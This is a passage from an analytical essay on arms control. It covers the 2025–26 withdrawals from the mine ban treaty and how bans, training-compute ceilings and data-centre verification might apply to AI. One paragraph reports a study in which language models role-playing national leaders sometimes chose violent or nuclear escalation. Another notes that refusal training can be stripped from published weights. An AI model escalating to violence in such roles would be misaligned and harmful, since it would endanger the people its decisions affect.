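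Finland is the best counterexample because it gave up a weapon it valued. It did not join the ban until 2012, and BASIC, a British-American security think tank, writes that it did so "despite an overwhelming belief" that its defence doctrine depended on mines. Its neighbour Russia had refused to join. Finland then destroyed about a million mines, finishing in 2015. It apparently did this because it also valued its standing among countries that supported the ban.

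By 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces no longer considered mines "a critical and necessary capability", and explained that they had adapted to the existing restrictions. The army found other ways to defend its territory because the ban had taken its mines away, and only then did the mines look dispensable, which is the reverse of the order the sceptic assumes. A general's statement that mines are unnecessary may therefore be a result of the ban as well as a reason for it.

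### The withdrawals

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Convention on 18 March 2025. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*.

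The three Baltic states gave notice in June 2025 and left the treaty on 27 December. Finland gave notice in July and left on 10 January 2026. Poland gave notice in August and left on 20 February.

The Finnish prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat, but the Convention gives a worried government a reason to leave before one arises. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war by then remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop states from leaving just when mines became tempting, but the rule may also have led countries that feared a war to leave sooner.

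*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, Anna Savolainen's November 2026 study for the Swedish defence research agency FOI, examines why Finland changed its mind. She finds several causes, including politics in Finland and the United States, but puts most weight on new assessments of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine, where soldiers had seen minefields slow large attacks. This supports part of the sceptic's case, since the treaty lost these members when they again considered the weapon useful.

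Finland has moved quickly since leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reported in October that the country was preparing to restart domestic production. A million mines would roughly replace the number Finland destroyed. That is also nearly nine times the 115,000 mines that deminers destroyed in 2025, a figure from MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Lithuania and Poland have said they will make mines too.

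#### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the Convention until the war ended. Its lawyers argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending a treaty under general treaty law. When Ukraine joined the Convention, Russia, Britain and the United States had all promised not to use force against it.

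Landmine Monitor replies that the Convention applies "under any circumstances", so war cannot count as a circumstance its members failed to foresee. The argument is strong because a mine ban that lapsed whenever a member was invaded would protect hardly anyone. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object to the suspension, and Canada and the UN also say the treaty doesn't allow it.

Ukraine's behaviour gives mixed evidence about stigma. In its official report of April 2025, Ukraine insisted, partly in capital letters, that it did not produce anti-personnel mines. Meanwhile, Ukrainian volunteers were openly raising money online to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers. President Zelensky publicly thanked the United States for mines he called "essential" to stop Russian assaults. The government still felt a need to deny producing mines, but no longer felt a need to deny receiving them.

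### What the withdrawals say about the norm

One reading is that the norm held only while the threat was low, and the geography of the withdrawals supports this. Six NATO countries in the Convention had a land border with Russia. Five of them left, and no other member has followed. The sixth, Norway, which has a short border with Russia in the far north, stayed and criticised the withdrawals. Fear of Russia therefore predicts very well which countries left, although it did not make leaving inevitable.

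The withdrawals can also be read as evidence that the norm still influences governments. The five governments announced their plans, held votes, explained their decisions and obeyed the treaty until their notice periods ended. In *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Foreign Ministry still professes commitment to the treaty's humanitarian aims. By contrast, Russia developed its banned 9M729 missile in secret while remaining in the INF Treaty.

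This second reading gives the norm too much credit. A country that wants minefields to deter an invasion has good reason to publicise them. The political backlash was also modest. At least 22 member states and 101 Nobel laureates expressed concern, but Landmine Monitor, which supports the ban, called the public reaction "relatively muted". In Finland, nine-tenths of the members of parliament who voted wanted to leave. These governments had earlier endorsed the norm publicly at little political risk. Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty in October 2024, less than six months before announcing its plan to leave.

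The first reading is closer to the truth, though "only" is too strong. Finland gave up its mines at some military risk, and exports nearly stopped for a quarter of a century, even among countries that had not promised to stop them. Stigma seems to have made it easier to do without mines where they were of moderate value, but it did not outweigh the fear of invasion.

The remaining members may still create some difficulties for states that leave. The Convention forbids its members to help anyone lay mines, and Savolainen expects this to complicate joint defence between Finland and Sweden, which interprets the rule strictly.

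After leaving the Ottawa Convention, the five countries remain bound by the amended mines protocol, which campaigners considered inadequate in 1996. Finland's new mines will have to be detectable, and its soldiers will have to fence the long-lasting ones or use types that destroy themselves. When the INF Treaty ended, by contrast, no weaker limit on the same missiles replaced it.

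## Bans and ceilings for artificial intelligence

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the amended mines protocol. These weapons can find and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Campaigners want to ban them, and also want bans in other areas of artificial intelligence (AI). The most detailed proposals for limiting the training of the most powerful AI models would set ceilings.

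### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Most governments at the convention's 2026 review conference in Geneva wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers were opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one. These states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the mine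 ban did in 1996, but probably without the United States and Russia.

In September the experts had at least agreed to describe the systems under discussion as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording leaves open which components belong to the weapon. An earlier draft covered only "functionally integrated" components. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have fallen outside that definition, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording requires only that the components operate together. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a third unit fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes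 that it is not necessarily possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

The experts' July draft prohibited some autonomous weapons, in particular any whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed this but wanted more than a restatement of existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is almost how the Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, but armies could use them only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude things that are military only because of how they are being used, such as a bus carrying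 soldiers, which may be full of civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

The ICRC's proposed ban would be easy to understand but harder to check than the ban on mines. A Claymore mine becomes unlawful when a soldier attaches a tripwire, which an inspector can see. A drone that targets tanks could look exactly like one that targets people, and its owner could turn one into the other by changing the software. An investigator would probably have to work backwards from an attack, as the chemical weapons inspectors did at Douma.

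### Bans on uses and on superintelligence

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Act defines much of what it bans by purpose.

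Two public appeals in 2025 asked for worldwide bans. In September the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. It suggested banning, among other things, giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human permission. In October the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

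A ban on superintelligence would have an advantage over most arms treaties because nobody has such a system yet, so no government would have to give one up. Late detection could be a bigger problem, though. American officials discovered the Eastern European SS-23s two years late, but those missiles did little harm in the meantime. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the statement's signatories fear, discovering a finished system would be too late. A workable ban therefore has to restrict an earlier step that other countries can observe, and most detailed proposals would restrict training.

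### Thresholds and ceilings on training

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts while training the model on data. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips and can last for months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend training compute as an imperfect but practical measure of risk. Regulators can count it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. A rule can limit either the total operations in a training run or the number a group of chips can perform each second, and the choice matters, as it did for launchers and warheads. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second needs about 28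 hours to reach 10^25 operations, and one a tenth as fast needs about 12 days. A limit on speed alone would therefore mostly delay a large training run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Above that threshold, the developer has to assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but the Act sets no ceiling on the model's size.

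Scher and colleagues proposed a real ceiling in 2025. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, outlines how it would work:

- States forbid training runs above an agreed number of operations.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.
- They restrict research that would make the limit less effective, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI.
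- Other states verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models. The training limit resembles the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, since it restricts the size of each run but not the number of runs. The agreement also contains two class bans, one on certain research and one on large chip clusters outside the monitored sites.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan sets no fixed limit on size, but the waiting period would limit speed by allowing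 at most four to six such steps a year.

Critics attacked Amodei from opposite directions. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was writing rules to suit itself. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that November accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This criticism does not address whether the proposed law would work, but it is a fair reason to want the government, not the company, to decide when a risk is too high.

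### How better algorithms loosen a ceiling

The same capability needs fewer operations every year because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^25 operations today, the number it will need after *t* years is

10^25 / 6^*t*

After two years, the computation needed for the capability falls to 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23. A ceiling just below 10^25 would have kept the capability out of reach at first, but two years later a developer could reach it with less than 3 per cent of the computation allowed.

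The rate is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

The change also affects what inspectors have to find. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips. At the sixfold rate, reaching the same capability takes about 90 chips two years later and two or three after four years. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, power demand falls in the first two years from about 4.5 megawatts to 125 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building might use. These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate and that a few chips have enough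 memory for the job, so the four-year figure is the least certain.

Estimating a model's capability from its training compute is similar to the problem American seismologists had in estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from tremors. The rock under the Semipalatinsk test site stayed the same, so a measurement on site could settle how tremors converted into yields, but the conversion from compute to capability changes every month.

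*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, gives recent evidence that a ceiling on training compute can miss highly capable models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world in some respects when they came out. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, had required companies to report training runs only above 10^26, and a ceiling at that level would not have stopped these models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders were misjudging the number that a treaty would limit. He still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is an argument for tracking chips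 even if the compute used in one training run is a poor guide to danger.

Regulators can respond by lowering the limit. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it whenever a new model uses fewer operations to match an older one's results on a broad set of tests. Their proposal includes a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

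A treaty is much harder to revise repeatedly. To keep pace with a sixfold annual gain, states would have to cut the ceiling by more than 80 per cent every year, and each cut would ban training that had been legal the year before. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a year and a half after the Salisbury poisoning to add the Novichok agents to their lists. A treaty could schedule automatic cuts, but its drafters would have to guess the rate.

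Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research to slow the improvement itself. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. So far, relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so a secret programme that recruited several of them might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments might not let inspectors into classified laboratories. Monitoring human researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

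### Three kinds of rule compared

The table applies the questions raised by missiles and chemicals to three things that an AI agreement might restrict.

| | A prohibited use, such as reading workers' emotions | A dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon | A very large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an observer recognise it? | Only with evidence of its purpose | Only by testing the model | The data centre, yes; the training, only with access |
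| Permitted look-alike | A camera that checks drivers for fatigue | A model that helps to design vaccines | The same chips answering customers' questions |
| Can it be destroyed? | The practice can end, but the software may remain | Nobody can verify that every copy is gone | The chips can, but not a model already copied elsewhere |
| Does a hidden one lose value? | Often, because someone has to act on the results | Slowly, if rivals stand still | A hidden site has to go on running for weeks or months |
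| Where might effort move? | Permitted purposes, or other countries | Specialised models, or more computing per answer | Smaller runs, scattered chips and better algorithms |

#### Recognising a violation

Unlike a hidden missile, a banned use of AI affects people who may report it. A worker disciplined because an AI system judged that she looked bored may complain, and a regulator can then demand contracts and software records. This works less well when people don't know that an AI system has judged them, such as when a company uses one to reject job applicants without telling them.

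A dangerous capability is harder to recognise because it doesn't correspond to any visible part of a model. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives the example of a rule that would require developers to stop training a large model if its skill at cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. The rule is clear, but its result depends on the test. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) points out that the test questions may have been in the model's training data, and that a fixed set of scenarios can miss risks nobody anticipated. Hickey would add red-teaming, in which experts look for dangerous behaviour.

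Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave five language models the roles of national leaders in simulated crises. The models usually chose peaceful actions, but most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear escalation. A tester who ran only a few simulations might have seen no escalation. Observing a behaviour once can prove that a model is capable of it, much as finding one missile proves a breach of a ban, but failing to observe it in a hundred tests cannot prove that the model is incapable of it.

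#### Telling it from something permitted

Missiles like the Pershing II had no civilian use, but nearly everything about a general-purpose AI model has one. Hickey, an employee of OpenAI, which sells such models, describes how a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield, and how one built for customer support could analyse intelligence reports. Before adaptation, the model is the same whether its owner plans a civilian or a military use, so inspecting it will not reveal which.

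A rule that permits an AI model with safeguards and bans it without them would be difficult to apply to published weights. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse questions about making weapons and blocking customers who keep asking. If the developer publishes the weights, however, users can alter them to remove the refusals.

#### Destroying what is banned

American and Soviet inspectors could confirm a rocket's destruction by watching a crew crush its casing, but watching someone delete an AI model proves very little, because another copy may exist. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the best openly published models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Developers also copy the weights across many chips during training and regularly save earlier versions. Even if secure equipment recorded every authorised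 copy, someone might still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer would be best placed to do so.

Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that went into the enrichment plant with the material that came out. No similar accounting works for an AI model, because making a copy does not use up the original. A ban on a dangerous model therefore has to take effect before anyone trains it, or governments would have to monitor every group of chips that could run it. Barnett explains that this is much harder because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

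#### What a hidden copy is worth

Nitze expected a secret missile force to decay without flight tests and trained crews, but a hidden AI model does not wear out. Its owner can test it indoors, out of satellites' view, and staff can practise on lawful models. The owner needs working chips, electricity and some engineers, all of which many ordinary companies have.

A hidden copy of a model also loses value if everyone else goes on improving theirs, because it will be out of date within a year or two. Under an effective ban it would keep its advantage, because the countries that obeyed would stop improving their models. Ford's warning about the last few nuclear warheads therefore applies here too, since a hidden exception to a ban on a dangerous capability is worth more the better the ban works.

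Military use is partly an exception. An army that wants to rely on a model in battle has to connect it to sensors and weapons, test the combination and train soldiers to use it, all of which is easier to notice than a file. A copy that can help its owner design a pathogen or write better AI software needs no such preparation, so the argument about decay is little reassurance in those cases.

#### Where the effort would go

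A limit on large training runs gives developers a reason to do more with small ones. They can spread the work over many clusters, each below the size that triggers monitoring. Barnett lists possible countermeasures, including lower limits on cluster size and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious data traffic, but each would make the system more intrusive or could fail against a skilled adversary. Developers can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when it answers a question. More of its capability then comes from computation during use, which the proposed ceiling does not limit.

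Bans on uses also have gaps. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies may sell products outside the EU that are banned within it. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not shops. Lawmakers left these gaps deliberately, as the INF negotiators did when they excluded sea- and air-launched missiles from their treaty.

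### Inspecting a data centre

A large training run is the easiest of the three to verify because it depends on equipment that states can find and count. But the chips that train a model can also run it for customers. An inspector who sees only that a data centre is busy cannot tell whether it is training a model or running one, just as a satellite could not show what was inside a closed missile canister leaving Votkinsk.

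*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that owners had accurately described each declared use of their chips, and that nobody was using large numbers of chips without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

They propose six methods:

- Security features in the chips could keep a record of what the chips did.
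- Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place, while inspectors repeated part of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether they got the same result.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
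- Intelligence agencies could look for anything the other methods missed.

The power meters would support a ledger like the one for mobile missiles. If a data centre used enough electricity for 10^25 operations and its owner declared only 4 × 10^24, inspectors would ask about the difference. They would also repeat some of the calculations, because an owner could try to hide a banned run by falsely describing it as lawful work.

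None of the technical methods is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around those based on chips, networks and sensors until they improve substantially. States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence much sooner, but how well these work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from Biopreparat was extremely valuable, but it came more than a decade into the programme.

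The six methods also apply only to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. In the worked example above, they would cover the run of 10^25 operations on 3,200 chips but not the 90-chip version two years later.

If states do not trust the monitoring, Barnett suggests they could disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. That would be far easier to check than what a running chip is doing, but it would also stop all the chips' lawful work.

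Registering the chips could give inspectors some of the advantages of a ban. If every large cluster has to be at a monitored site, any large cluster found elsewhere is a violation, whatever its chips are doing. Fetter and Garwin's tags were meant to do the same for missiles. But an unregistered cluster would still be hard to find, because chips emit no radiation and smuggled ones may leave no records. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips. Governments would then argue about hidden reserves that nobody had counted at the start, as they did over the SS-20.

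Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Governments would still have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets. Baker recommends that they start with a limited system and strengthen it later, much as the two superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the more important long-range ones.

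Baker's reading of the historical record is somewhat generous. He counts the INF Treaty's verification system among those with no known major failure. That is defensible if the 72 SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe were not a violation, but the system did not find them. He is more critical of early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. A data centre agreement could easily repeat that mistake.

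### What missile treaties can and cannot teach

Hickey draws a lesson from the INF Treaty about "distinguishability", or how easily one state can tell another's military activities from its civilian ones. In Hickey's view, the treaty was possible because both sides thought the missiles were destabilising and were confident that they could identify them. Military uses of AI are hard to tell from civilian ones. AI is also deeply integrated into the economy, so an inspector looking for military uses might come across many other secrets.

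Hickey therefore thinks it is more realistic to limit particular weapons than the models inside them. A drone has size, range and payload limits that another state can observe. Its software also tends to differ from an AI office assistant's, because it has to navigate, react quickly and run on a small on-board computer. This difference disappears in scientific research, where soldiers and civilians may want the same model. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a drone was using, because its owner could replace the software after they left.

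The INF record partly supports Hickey, although the two sides needed inspectors and special equipment to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, contrast this case with AI. Inspectors could tell which missile was inside a canister by measuring the neutrons coming from it. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions or abilities from its internal workings, but they have not produced a test whose results all experts would accept. Distinguishability can improve with research, as it did for missiles, but AI has no obvious equivalent of the neutron measurement.

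Many scholars doubt that nuclear weapons are the right comparison at all. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and collected the main objections:

- A nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, while AI is useful throughout the economy.
- Software is harder to detect than uranium or missiles.
- Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb.
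- Governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.
- AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it gives people a vocabulary for problems such as deterrence and verification, and shows that governments have seriously considered drastic controls before. People can also learn from it what will fail. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected this Baruch Plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. Rivals might see a ceiling on AI training in much the same way if the leading country proposed it just after finishing its own largest model.

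The objections are strongest against treating model weights like warheads. They are weaker against treating chips like missiles or uranium, because chips are physical, expensive and made in very few factories. The chip comparison is still limited, because a model trained on monitored chips, unlike a Pershing II missile, can be copied and taken elsewhere as a file.

Chemical and biological weapons are a better comparison for banned uses and capabilities, since they too involve things with many legitimate purposes. This comparison is less encouraging for supporters of a ban, because Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, grew inside a civilian industry for more than a decade while biological weapons were banned.

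### The argument over a ban

The best argument for banning the most dangerous AI is that if nobody can verify that a dangerous model has been deleted, the only reliable control is to prevent its creation. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce such a model, or how many untracked chips would make restraint impossible. He recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing monitoring early, so that they can still impose a ban later if they decide they need one. These steps would also be worthwhile for governments that only want to slow AI down, because they would need much the same equipment and inspections.

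A ban could also be simpler to administer than a system that judges models individually. Under Amodei's plan, officials would have to decide whether each proposed training run was too risky, and companies with large sums at stake would argue every case. A fixed limit leaves less to argue about once everyone has accepted the number. But the calculation of training efficiency shows that a fixed limit soon allows what it was meant to prevent.

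Opponents of a broad ban on AI object first that it would delay useful systems, which may contribute to medicine and science, along with dangerous ones. A pause in one country could also leave that country behind its rivals. These objections apply much less to a narrow ban, such as one on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, than to a limit on training.

Baker and colleagues want verification to succeed, but warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Some of the equipment that checks what a chip is doing could also shut it down, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A government that feared losing its hospitals' or army's computing in a dispute would probably want more protection.

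Supporters can reply that the Soviet Union and the United States accepted inspectors despite deep distrust. But each was trying to remove or limit missiles that the other had aimed at it or its allies. Governments still disagree about whether advanced AI is such a threat, and many see it mainly as a source of wealth and military strength. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI and suggest starting with measures that build confidence, such as sharing information about military research. Such measures would be easier to agree on than a ban or a ceiling, but they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.
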